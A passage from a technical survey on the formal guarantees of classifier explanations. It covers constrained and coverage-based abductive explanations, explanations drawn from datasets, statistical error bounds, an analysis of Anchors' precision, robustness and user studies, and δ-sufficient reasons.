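| Neural network with binary weights | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Contrastive explanations get larger because the changed input must now be possible too. In one example, changing a man's marital status from "separated" to "married" flips the label. But his record also says "not in family", and under one rule every man with that entry is separated, so both entries have to change.

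These shorter explanations are only as reliable as the rules used as constraints. The rules had no exceptions in the training data, but on held-out data they were right about 99% of the time on average. If an explanation depends on five rules and each fails for 1% of inputs, up to 5% of inputs could break at least one of them. Even a rule that looks certain can fail. For example, a trans man whose record says "male" can be pregnant, and the explanation {pregnant} would be wrong for him. Yu and colleagues provide an algorithm that lists the rules an explanation depends on, so a person can check them.

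### Correct explanations that miss the point

Constraints can also make a feature sufficient for reasons unrelated to how the model works. Yu and colleagues give an example with three binary features, a, b and c, and a classifier that returns 1 when at least two of them are 1. The input is (1, 1, 0), and a constraint requires a and b to both be 1 whenever c is 0. The set {c} is then a valid explanation for label 1, even though c = 0 counts against that label.

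Gorji and Rubin found something similar with a decision tree that predicts whether X has won a game of noughts and crosses. For one board where X has filled the top row, the prediction had 8 explanations without constraints. A constraint that no square holds both symbols raised this to 11, and the rules on taking turns raised it to 46. One of the 46 is that three particular squares are empty and the bottom-right corner holds a nought. In a finished game, that implies X won, but it leaves out the winning row.

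Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, filter out such explanations by looking at how many inputs they apply to. The coverage of a set S is the set of possible inputs that agree with x on S. A coverage-based explanation is a sufficient set whose coverage isn't strictly contained in that of another sufficient set. In the three-feature example, all the subset-minimal explanations have one feature:

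| Explanation | Possible inputs it covers |
|---|---|
| a = 1 | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) |
| b = 1 | (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) |
| c = 0 | (1, 1, 0) |

The condition a = 1 also covers the only input that c = 0 covers, so the new definition excludes {c} and keeps {a} and {b}.

Without constraints, this filter would change nothing for subset-minimal explanations, because one explanation of x can cover everything another covers only if its features are a subset of the other's. Constraints make this possible even when the two explanations share no features. Suppose a program offers an appointment to anyone who is female or pregnant, and the constraint is that every pregnant patient is female. For a pregnant woman, {female} and {pregnant} are both sufficient, but {female} covers every patient that {pregnant} does, so Cooper and Amgoud keep only {female}.

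Coverage alone doesn't remove every unnecessary feature. In the prenatal-scan example, {pregnant} and {pregnant, female} cover exactly the same patients. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define a version that also requires subset-minimality, and a stricter one that returns only one explanation from each group with equal coverage.

The filter can greatly shorten the list of explanations. In one of the paper's examples, the model returns the value of the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, there are 184,757 subset-minimal explanations under the constraint, but only the one that names the last feature is coverage-based.

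Wider coverage can require a longer explanation. For one head-injury patient, Gorji and Rubin found an explanation with three conditions, one of which placed the patient in a particular age group. Another had four conditions, two of which each ruled out one age group. The longer one covers more patients, so it is better under Cooper and Amgoud's definition. Gorji and Rubin return both, because the choice depends on whether the user values brevity or generality.

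### What constraints cost

Adding a list of simple constraints to a solver is easy, and Yu and colleagues found that it often made abductive explanations faster to compute. Comparing coverage is much harder. The deletion algorithm compares a set only with its own subsets, but a set with wider coverage may consist of entirely different features. The program has to rule out every such set, and may need to find a counterexample for each. Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether a sufficient set is coverage-based is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Π₂ᵖ consists of the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ, the class that contains the search for a smallest explanation of a neural network. Finding one coverage-based explanation takes at most n of these coverage tests for n features.

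Nobody can write down rules that separate possible images from impossible ones, but one could train a second model, an out-of-distribution detector, to recognise realistic images. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that, under mild conditions, explaining a model together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone.

Restricting the guarantee to realistic inputs removes much of the advantage of simple models. Finding the size of a smallest sufficient set for a linear model takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete when a neural network is used to detect which inputs are realistic. The solver must then search for a realistic input with another label, so the search has to account for the neural network as well as the linear model.

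Finding the smallest change that flips a linear model's label is easy, but it becomes NP-complete if a linear detector must also accept the changed input. One of the two can set a lower limit on a sum and the other an upper limit, so together they can force the sum to equal an exact number. Meeting that condition can require deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is a classic NP-complete problem.

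The detector can also be wrong. If it rejects a realistic image, the proof doesn't cover that image.

### Using only recorded inputs

Testing a feature set against a dataset takes much less computation. The set is a dataset-based sufficient explanation if every recorded row that agrees with the input on those features has the same label as the input. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this is the same as adding an artificial constraint that only the recorded inputs are possible.

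To test a set on the dataset, a program compares up to n features in each of the m rows, which takes O(mn) time. The deletion algorithm needs n such tests, so it finds a subset-minimal set in O(mn²) time. Over the full feature space, however, testing one set is coNP-complete for a general classifier. The dataset test also uses the model's recorded labels, so it doesn't need to query the model.

Cooper and Amgoud illustrate the difference with a classifier that returns 1 when features 1 and 2 are both 1, or when features 3 and 4 are both 1. The dataset has six of the sixteen possible inputs:

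| Row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the input to explain is row 5, deletion tries to free features 1 to 4 in order. It frees features 1 and 2 because only row 4 matches row 5 on features 3 and 4, and both rows have label 1. It keeps feature 3 because row 2 matches row 5 on feature 4 but has label 0, and it keeps feature 4 because row 3 matches row 5 on feature 3 but has label 0. The result, {3, 4}, is also an abductive explanation over the whole space.

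Deletion in the reverse order returns {1}. Only rows 5 and 6 have feature 1 equal to 1, and both have label 1. But the classifier gives label 0 to (1, 0, 0, 0), which isn't in the table. The dataset doesn't show which of the two explanations is false.

The problem gets worse with more features, because a few values may single out one row. If nobody else in a table has the applicant's exact income, {income} passes the test even though no other row supports it.

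### Explanations that contradict each other

Explanations from a dataset can also contradict one another. This can't happen over the full feature space, because if an input matched the explanations for two different labels, the model would have to give it both.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study ten desirable properties of methods that work from a dataset, and identify five combinations that no method can satisfy. The most important conflict involves three properties of methods whose explanations consist of the input's own values:

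- Success: every input in the dataset gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: removing any feature from an explanation would let in a recorded row with another label.
- Coherence: no conceivable input matches the explanations for two different labels.

Their proof needs only three rows with two features: (0, 1) with label A, (1, 0) with label B, and (0, 0) with label C. For the first row, "feature 1 is 0" is not enough, because the third row also has that value but is labeled C. The only irreducible explanation is "feature 2 is 1". By the same reasoning, the second row's only irreducible explanation is "feature 1 is 1". The unrecorded input (1, 1) matches both explanations, so they imply both label A and label B for it.

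A method therefore has to give up one of the three properties. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-Based Explanations*, had already introduced functions that avoid contradictions but leave some inputs without an explanation. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui give up irreducibility instead. They prove that a method guarantees success and coherence exactly when it draws its explanations from one contradiction-free collection that covers every row. They discuss three such methods:

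- The trivial explainer returns the whole input.
- The irrefutable explainer keeps only those sets that don't contradict any other set that passes the dataset test.
- The surrogate explainer builds a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that matches every recorded label. It then explains the simpler model over the whole feature space.

They compared these explanations on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, assuming a classifier that labels all of them correctly. The ordinary dataset-based explanation is that an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and a crow is a bird because it has feathers. By these explanations, an animal that gave milk and had feathers would be both a mammal and a bird. One irrefutable explanation for the antelope has 14 features, and removing any of them would make it refutable. The surrogate tree's explanation is only "gives milk" for the antelope,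 and "gives no milk and has feathers" for the crow.

The surrogate tree's explanations are short and consistent, but their guarantee applies only to the tree. The tree agrees with the original classifier on the 101 recorded animals and may disagree with it on any other. Irrefutable explanations have a similar limit, because the dataset doesn't show how the classifier treats unrecorded inputs.

Another of the five conflicts concerns new data. Suppose the dataset contains (0, 0) with label 0 and (0, 1) with label 1. The only irreducible explanation for the first row is "feature 2 is 0". Adding the row (1, 0) with label 1 refutes that explanation and leaves only the full input. No method that guarantees success and irreducibility can avoid such revisions and still pass the dataset test.

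### What a clean record proves

A dataset-based explanation is certain only for the recorded rows, but a standard calculation extends it to new inputs under some assumptions. Suppose someone fixes the set S before looking at the data, and m rows match the input on S, not counting the explained input itself, which matches by construction. Suppose also that these rows are independent draws from the population in which the model will be used, that their labels are the model's own outputs, and that they all have the same label as the input.

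Let p be the error rate of S, meaning the share of matching inputs in the population that get another label. The chance that m random matching rows contain no violation is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−pm). If p were larger than ln(1/γ)/m, this chance would be below γ. So with confidence 1 − γ,

p ≤ ln(1/γ) / m.

For m = 100 matching rows and 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 3.0%. Lowering this bound below 1% takes 300 matching rows. In the six-row table, {1} has only one matching row besides the input, so the formula gives a useless bound of 300%.

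This calculation is invalid if S was chosen using the same rows. Twenty features have about a million subsets. A subset with an error rate of 10% has only a 0.003% chance of passing 100 rows without a violation, but if every subset were that bad and had 100 matching rows, we would expect about 28 to pass. A search that keeps any subset that passes may well return one of these.

A union bound corrects for this by dividing the permitted failure probability γ among all 2ⁿ subsets. The bound becomes

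p ≤ (n ln 2 + ln(1/γ)) / m,

where m is the number of rows that match the chosen set. The deletion algorithm tests only n sets, but which ones it tests depends on the data, so the correction has to include every set it might have reached. Limiting explanations to a few features in advance makes the correction smaller, and testing on fresh rows makes it unnecessary.

| Choice of S, with 20 features | Matching rows | Bound on error rate at 95% confidence |
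|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 100 | 3.0% |
| Any set of up to 3 features, chosen on the same rows | 100 | 10.2% |
| Any subset, chosen on the same rows | 100 | 16.9% |
| Any subset, chosen on other rows and tested on fresh ones | 50 | 6.0% |

Choosing the subset on half the data and computing the bound on the other half therefore gives a better bound here than using all the data for both steps. For MNIST's 784 pixels, choosing among all subsets and computing the bound on the same images would require more than 54,000 matching images to get the bound down to 1%.

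The union bound is conservative, so the true error rate may be much lower. All these figures depend on the rows resembling future inputs. They don't hold if the population changes or if the same person appears in many rows, and they don't carry over to artificial inputs made by perturbing the original. They also describe an average, so an explanation with a 3% error rate could fail every time for a small group of people.

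Longer explanations are harder to certify in this way because each added feature tends to reduce the number of matching rows in the dataset. This loosens the bound even when the explanation has become more accurate. Over the whole feature space, by contrast, adding a feature to a sufficient set can never weaken the guarantee.

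## What does an Anchors rule guarantee?

A recorded dataset contains a limited number of rows that match an explanation, but a program that can query the model can generate more inputs and check the label the model gives each one. Anchors, the tool whose rules Ignatiev and colleagues mostly refuted on four of five datasets, works this way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018, *Anchors*) designed it to need only a classifier's outputs, not its internal numbers, so that it can explain any classifier.

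### The condition a rule has to meet

An Anchors rule is a list of conditions that the explained input meets. For text, each condition is that a certain word is present. For a table, each condition is that a feature has a certain value or falls within a range, such as "credit score at most 649". One sentiment classifier in the 2018 paper labelled "This movie is not bad" positive, and the rule was that the text contains "not" and "bad".

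The program tests a rule on random variations of the input, drawn from a perturbation distribution D. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. For tables, they keep the values in the rule and copy the others from a random row of the data. For images, they keep some patches and lay another image over the rest.

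The precision of a rule A, or prec(A), is the share of variations meeting the rule that get the same label as x. Its coverage is the probability that a variation drawn from D meets the rule at all. The program looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least a threshold τ, which the paper sets to 0.95. Since it can only estimate precision from samples, the actual condition is

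P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − γ.

The 2018 paper sets the failure probability to 0.05 and calls it δ. This report calls it γ because δ already stands for a precision threshold in "δ-sufficient reason". With these settings, the label may change for up to one variation in twenty even when the certificate is correct, and the certificate may be wrong in up to one run in twenty.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

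The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so Anchors can't try them all. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that even approximating the best rule of a limited size is infeasible in the worst case. Anchors builds its rule greedily, starting with an empty rule that applies to every input. Each round, it tries adding each remaining condition and keeps the candidate with the highest precision. It stops when a candidate's precision passes the threshold.

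The linear model with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and threshold 5 is small enough that we can compute every precision exactly. Suppose each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the search goes as follows.

| Round | Precision of each candidate | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} 0.50, {3} 0.44, {4} 0.31, {2} 0.19, {5} 0.19 | {1} |
| 2 | {1, 3} 0.88, {1, 4} 0.63, {1, 2} 0.38, {1, 5} 0.38 | {1, 3} |
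| 3 | {1, 3, 4} 1.00, {1, 2, 3} 0.75, {1, 3, 5} 0.75 | {1, 3, 4} |

The final rule has a coverage of 1/8 and matches the abductive explanation. But a program relying on samples could only report that the rule's precision is above 0.95, not that it is 1.

For a real classifier, the program has to estimate all these precisions, and each sample requires a query to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull draws one variation that meets the rule. The pull wins if the label stays the same.

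Anchors compares candidate rules using KL-LUCB, which Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. At each step it draws samples for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the first's lower bound. Candidates that are clearly bad get few samples.

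The "KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true precision q would account for an observed average p:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

After n samples, a value of q remains plausible if n · d(p, q) is at most about ln(1/γ). KL-LUCB uses a somewhat larger limit because it checks the bounds repeatedly as samples arrive.

These bounds are much tighter than Hoeffding's when the precision is close to 1. If every sample keeps the label, the simple KL bound exceeds 0.95 after 59 samples at γ = 0.05, while Hoeffding's needs 600. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2017) makes the general point that the two kinds of bound may differ little unless success rates are close to 0 or 1. KL bounds therefore suit Anchors rules, which are meant to have precision close to 1. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016)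 describes an earlier version of the method that used Hoeffding bounds and looked for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage.

Once KL-LUCB has picked a candidate, the program compares the bounds on the candidate's precision with τ. If τ lies between them, it keeps sampling until the lower bound rises above τ or the upper bound falls below it. This can take many samples when the true precision is close to τ. For a true precision of 0.96, the same formula gives about 2,700.

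### Which steps have a proof behind them

Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan proved that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the precision of the candidate KL-LUCB picks is within ε of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1. In the first round of the example, the precision of {3} is only 0.06 below that of {1}, so the algorithm could pick {3} instead without violating the guarantee. The comparison with τ gives the second guarantee, that the returned rule is precise enough.

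Neither guarantee applies to the rule's length or coverage. Take a classifier with five binary features that returns 1 when features 1 and 2 are equal, or when features 3, 4 and 5 are all 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the rule {1, 2} has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. But feature 1 alone gives a precision of 0.56, compared with 0.63 for feature 3, 4 or 5. A greedy search that adds the feature with the highest precision at each step therefore starts with one of those three and ends with {3, 4, 5}, which is longer than {1, 2} and has half the coverage.

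Ribeiro and colleagues reduce this problem with a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates after each round instead of one. The search returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass the threshold, and it discards any candidate whose coverage is lower than the best rule's so far. In the five-feature example, the beam would keep all the single features and find {1, 2}. With hundreds of features, the search can still miss a useful pair if it drops both features in the first round because neither looks promising alone.

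The search always ends, because a rule that lists the whole input has a precision of 1. Some rules list nearly the whole input. For one person in the census data, whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the rule had nine conditions. It was valid, but the user could learn little from it except that the case was close to the model's decision boundary.

The first guarantee covers only one round, but a search has several and may compare many rules with τ. Each comparison has its own chance of passing a rule that isn't precise enough. Unless the program divides γ among all these comparisons, the chance that the final certificate is wrong can be higher than 5%.

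Users may also run Anchors with much weaker settings. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) speeds up the search by storing partly built rules and adapting them to similar inputs. This cut the average time to explain a sentiment prediction by the language model Llama 3 8B from 513 seconds to 59, but the rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The new search ends with the same precision test, so reusing old rules doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the experiments set the failure probability to 0.6, which the paper describes as the Anchors default. Under the paper's definition, a rule then has to meet the threshold with a probability of only 40%, compared with 95% in 2018. Elsewhere the paper treats the same symbol as the probability of success, which would make the figure 60%.

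Precision can also be lower than the threshold when someone else measures it. *MiSS* (2026) tested Anchors on classifiers of 3D shapes. The rules had an average precision of 94% and 96% for two networks on one dataset, but only 59% and 83% on another. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall that large. The search may have stopped early, or the test may have used different variations than the search did.

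### The certificate covers one way of changing the text

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) found that the official Anchors code for text differs from the 2018 paper. By default, the code independently replaces each word outside the rule with probability 1/2, using a placeholder for an unknown word instead of a similar word. It also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts.

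This can make an important word disappear from the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". A review has "good" once and "very" m times. With only "good" in the rule, the label changes when the coin removes every "very", which happens with probability 1/2ᵐ. The precision of the rule {"good"} is therefore

1 − 1/2ᵐ,

which is 0.938 for m = 4 and 0.969 for m = 5. With four copies of "very", the rule needs both words to reach 0.95. With five, "good" is enough, and the shorter rule wins. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official code 100 times on each kind of review, and "very" did mostly vanish from the rule when they added the fifth copy.

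The certificate for {"good"} is correct, since at least 95% of the variations keep their label. But a user would naturally read the rule as "reviews that contain 'good' are positive", and the classifier labels every review that has "good" without "very" as negative. The variations of this review almost never include such a case, because Anchors flips a separate coin to decide whether to remove each copy of "very". LIME removes all copies of a word together, so its variations would include such reviews.

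The results are more reassuring for other classifiers. Lopardo and colleagues analysed an idealised version of Anchors that checks every possible rule. They considered classifiers whose only inputs are word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily. For such a linear classifier, they proved under mild conditions that a close approximation of the method picks words that support the label, starting with those that contribute most per occurrence. The idealised version also never includes a word that the classifier does not use, although the official code can, because it relies on estimates and an approximate search.

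They then compared the official code's rules with this prediction for logistic models, a type of linear classifier, on three sets of reviews. They measured overlap as the number of words shared by the rule and the prediction, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The average overlap was between 0.32 and 0.69 over all positive reviews, and between 0.59 and 0.82 when the classifier's confidence was below 0.75. For neural networks, they predicted the rule from how sensitive the output was to each word, and the overlap on low-confidence reviews was 0.68 to 0.83.

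The match is worse for confident predictions because many short rules pass the threshold. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) notes that the official code picks one of them at random. Two users who explain the same confident prediction may therefore get rules with different words, and both rules may omit the words that matter most.

### How a rule can be 99.6% precise and still not robust

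La Malfa and colleagues checked whether Anchors rules hold for every change in a bounded region. They computed rules for their sentiment networks, using variations that a language model generated to fit the context. They then tested each rule with a verifier over k-nearest-neighbour boxes, in which every free word can take any vector in a box around its k closest words.

| Network | Texts | k | Average precision | Rules that were robust |
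|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

With 40 texts per dataset, 12.5% and 7.5% would be five and three rules. These are small numbers, but most of the rules clearly failed. The convolutional networks' rules had to hold over larger boxes, so the table doesn't show that these networks are worse.

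The two columns can differ because precision allows some counterexamples, whereas a single one anywhere in the region makes a rule non-robust. In the linear model, even the empty rule can have high precision without being robust. Suppose each feature of the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) can move by up to 0.12 while staying between 0 and 1. With nothing fixed, the score can fall by 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.24 = 1.2, which is more than the margin of 1, so the empty rule isn't robust. But for the score to fall by more than 1, features 1, 3 and 4 must lower it almost as much as they can while features 2 and 5 barely move. If each feature moves by an independent, uniformly random amount, this happens only 0.35% of the time. The empty rule therefore has a precision of 99.65%, and a batch of 59 samples would contain no counterexample about four times in five.

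Text inputs can have far more counterexamples, even when counterexamples are rare. If a rule leaves 20 words free and each has 15 possible replacements, there are about 3 × 10²³ combinations. If all were equally likely, a rule with a precision of 0.996 would still leave more than 10²¹ combinations with a different label.

The gap also arises because the language model only produces real words, while the boxes include vectors that match no word. A rule could have a precision of exactly 1 and still fail the robustness test because of a vector that sampling can never reach. Some failures may therefore not matter to someone who only cares about real sentences, but the test doesn't show how many.

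How well a precise rule does depends less on the size of the region than on whether the samples reach the places where the label changes. La Malfa and colleagues had expected precise rules to do fairly well, because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts the language model can produce.

Conversely, if a set of words is robust in a region, and D only produces texts inside that region, the set has a precision of 1. Any variation that keeps those words is one of the completions the verifier has covered, so it must have the original label. But if D can replace a word with one outside its box, a robust explanation may have a precision below 1. The usual Anchors distribution isn't confined to the boxes, so for the rules in the table neither guarantee implies the other.

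La Malfa and colleagues add that Anchors was not designed to provide robustness guarantees. This is fair, because its own condition allows some variations to change the label. The results are more of a warning to users who read "99.6% precision" as meaning that only highly unusual inputs could change the label. An adversary who looks for an input that changes the label will usually find one.

### Repairing a rule

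La Malfa and colleagues repair a rule by searching for an optimal robust explanation that must include all of the rule's words. If the search counts every word equally, it adds as few words as possible.

In the linear model with changes of up to 0.12, adding any one of features 1, 3 and 4 to the empty rule is enough to guarantee the prediction. Fixing feature 1, 3 or 4 reduces the largest possible fall to 0.6, 0.84 or 0.96 respectively, all below the margin.

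The repaired rule can still contain features it doesn't need. If the changes can be as large as 0.18 and the original rule is {4}, the repair has to add feature 1 or 3. Adding feature 1 gives {1, 4}, even though {1} is sufficient by itself. This happens because the method finds the smallest addition to the original rule, which doesn't always produce the shortest robust explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues had already repaired Anchors rules for boosted trees in 2019, over the whole feature space. Their method is the deletion algorithm, but it tries to free the features outside the rule before those inside it. The repaired rule is subset-minimal, so it can drop parts of the original rule, but the method doesn't guarantee the smallest change.

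In the pit viper example, the repaired explanation keeps "no milk" and "no fins", drops "no hair" and "no teeth", and adds "no feathers", "backbone", "no legs" and "tail". The toad no longer matches it.

| Dataset | Conditions in the Anchors rule | Conditions after repair or trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Adult (census) | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| COMPAS | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Recidivism | 3.3 | 6.0 |
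| German credit | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These averages include the rules that were already correct, some of which the algorithm could shorten. A repair took less than half a second on average for every dataset except German credit, where it took about eight seconds. For models of this size, a proof takes little computing time but can make the rule several times as long. On the lending data, where 97% of the Anchors rules were already correct, it adds almost nothing to their length.

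### Applying a rule to new cases

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people to use rules to predict what a model would do with other inputs. They first simulated a user who applies a rule to every new row that matches it. Across three datasets and three types of model, the rules predicted the model's output correctly 93.4% to 99.7% of the time on average, and seven of the nine averages were above 95%. So the certificate carried over well to real rows here, probably because the variations for tables are built from real rows.

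The rules applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the new rows. Showing several rules increases coverage. For one recidivism model, ten well-chosen rules together covered about half the rows. Low coverage also makes a rule hard to check on real data. At 1.1% coverage, it would take about 5,400 rows to find 59 that match. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) similarly notes that local explanations in general may be accurate only in extremely small regions, and auditing them would then take a very large number of samples.

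A user who collects several Anchors rules may find that two of them give different labels for the same input. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) tested Anchors in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* and found that it does not prevent such conflicts. Ribeiro and colleagues had thought them unlikely because each rule is precise.

Two Anchors rules with different labels can both meet their precision thresholds and still match some of the same inputs. Suppose each rule covers 10% of the inputs and has a precision of at least 95% under the same distribution. Every input that matches both is an error for at least one of them, so at most 1% of inputs can match both. But Siala and colleagues count a conflict whenever any possible input matches both rules, even an extremely rare one. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a user who meets a conflict could raise the precision threshold,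 but *ReasonX* (2026) found that this makes the rules longer and reduces their coverage.

The 2018 paper also reports a test of Anchors with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the two tabular datasets, the students first looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. For two pictures, they predicted a model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Each student used LIME for one dataset and one picture, and Anchors for the others. The students were told to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

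| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One Anchors rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | answered 80%, 55% right | answered 89%, 68% right | answered 43%, 100% right |
| Recidivism | answered 64%, 83% right | answered 55%, 98% right | answered 25%, 98% right |
| Picture 1 | answered 40%, 62% right | answered 72%, 58% right | answered 32%, 93% right |
| Picture 2 | answered 31%, 68% right | answered 54%, 76% right | answered 27%, 99% right |

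With Anchors, the students were nearly always right when they answered, and they took about half as long per prediction as with LIME. 21 of the 26 preferred Anchors. But they answered far less often with it. Multiplying the share of cases they answered by their accuracy on those cases gives roughly the share of all cases they predicted correctly. For the census data, this was 43% with one Anchors rule and 61% with LIME, and it was also higher with LIME on the other three tasks. People learned from the rules when to answer, which is useful if a wrong prediction does more harm than no prediction.

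In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) removed the option of not answering. They tested 32 students on film reviews and the same census data, and collected over 2,100 predictions. They chose equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that students couldn't do well by guessing the true label. Anchors raised the students' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on the reviews and 5.0 on the census data, but neither gain was statistically significant. LIME raised it by a statistically significant 11.3 points on the census data.

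The margins of error were about nine points either way, so the study may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from Anchors. The result fits the rules' low coverage, since the precision guarantee covers only inputs that match the rule and doesn't help a student predict the rest.

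## What changes when an explanation need only hold with high probability?

Anchors allows a precision below 1 but doesn't guarantee a short rule. In 2019, Wäldchen and colleagues studied how short an explanation can be if it only has to reach a given precision, and whether a program can find the shortest one. They considered classifiers with binary features and equally likely completions. A δ-sufficient reason is a set of features with a precision of at least δ. They called it a "δ-relevant set", and some later papers call it a "probabilistic abductive explanation".

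At δ = 1 this is an ordinary sufficient explanation. Lowering δ can shorten the smallest explanation but never lengthen it, because a set with precision of at least 0.99 also has precision of at least 0.9.

### One feature instead of 251

Subercaseaux and colleagues use a linear model with 1,000 binary features to show how much smaller an explanation can be when it need only hold with high probability. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. Every feature of the input is 1, so the score is 1,999 and the label is 1.

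A set that guarantees this label must include feature 1, because the other 999 features can add up to at most 999. It must also include at least 250 of the others, so that the total still reaches 1,250 when all the rest are 0. The smallest sufficient explanation therefore has 251 features.

If only feature 1 is fixed, the label stays the same as long as at least 250 of the other 999 features equal 1. When each of them is 0 or 1 with equal probability, about 500 will be 1, and the number rarely differs from 500 by more than 50. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the precision of {1} is above 0.999999. Hoeffding's inequality shows that it is far closer to 1, because the chance of fewer than 250 ones is below 10⁻⁵⁴.

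The label changes if feature 1 stays at 1 and all the others become 0, because the score is then only 1,000. About 10²⁴² of the roughly 10³⁰⁰ completions of {1} have too few ones and get label 0. That is a tiny share, but someone who can set the free features needs only one of them to change the label. The 251-feature explanation rules out all such completions.

The high precision also depends on the distribution. If each free feature equalled 1 with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, about 200 would equal 1 on average. Fewer than one completion in 10,000 would then keep the label, even though the model, the input and the explanation had not changed.

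A small increase in the probability threshold δ can also make the shortest explanation much longer. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any threshold and any increase in it, however small, there are linear models whose smallest explanation grows by a factor close to the square root of the number of features. A model with a short explanation at δ = 0.95 may therefore have no short one at 0.96.

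### Adding a feature can lower the precision

For the linear model with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and threshold 5, the explanation shrinks less. If all completions are equally likely, the sets that the Anchors search picked for the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) are the best of each size. The precision rises from 1/4 with nothing fixed to 1/2 for {1}, 7/8 for {1, 3} and 1 for {1, 3, 4}.

A user who accepts a precision of 7/8 can therefore leave out one of the three features that a full guarantee requires. Of the eight completions of {1, 3}, only (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) changes the label. It has a score of 4 and differs from the input only in feature 4. So an explanation that holds for 7/8 of completions can fail when a single feature of the input changes.

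Fixing more features can lower the precision. Fixing feature 2 as well as feature 1, for example, lowers it from 1/2 to 3/8. Half of the completions of {1} have feature 2 at 0, and 3/8 of these get label 1. The other half have it at 1, and 5/8 of these get label 1, so the average is 1/2. Fixing feature 2 at 0, its value in the input, leaves only the first half. Fixing feature 5 as well lowers the precision to 1/4.

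Adding features to a sufficient explanation always preserves its guarantee. When precision is below 1, however, some completions change the label, and fixing another feature can increase their share among those that remain. A longer probabilistic explanation can therefore be less reliable than a shorter one.

### Why deletion can stop too early

One pass of the deletion algorithm is enough for ordinary abductive explanations because removing features from an insufficient set never makes it sufficient. But removing features from a set can raise its precision from below the threshold to above it.

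In the running example, this already causes a problem at δ = 0.8:

| Feature tested | Features still fixed | Precision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/2 | keep feature 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | drop feature 2 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 1/2 | keep feature 3 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 3/4 | keep feature 4 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 | drop feature 5 |

The algorithm returns {1, 3, 4}, although {1, 3} has a precision of 7/8 and would have been enough. When it tested feature 4, feature 5 was still fixed at a value that counts against the label. Freeing feature 5 made feature 4 unnecessary, but the algorithm did not test feature 4 again.

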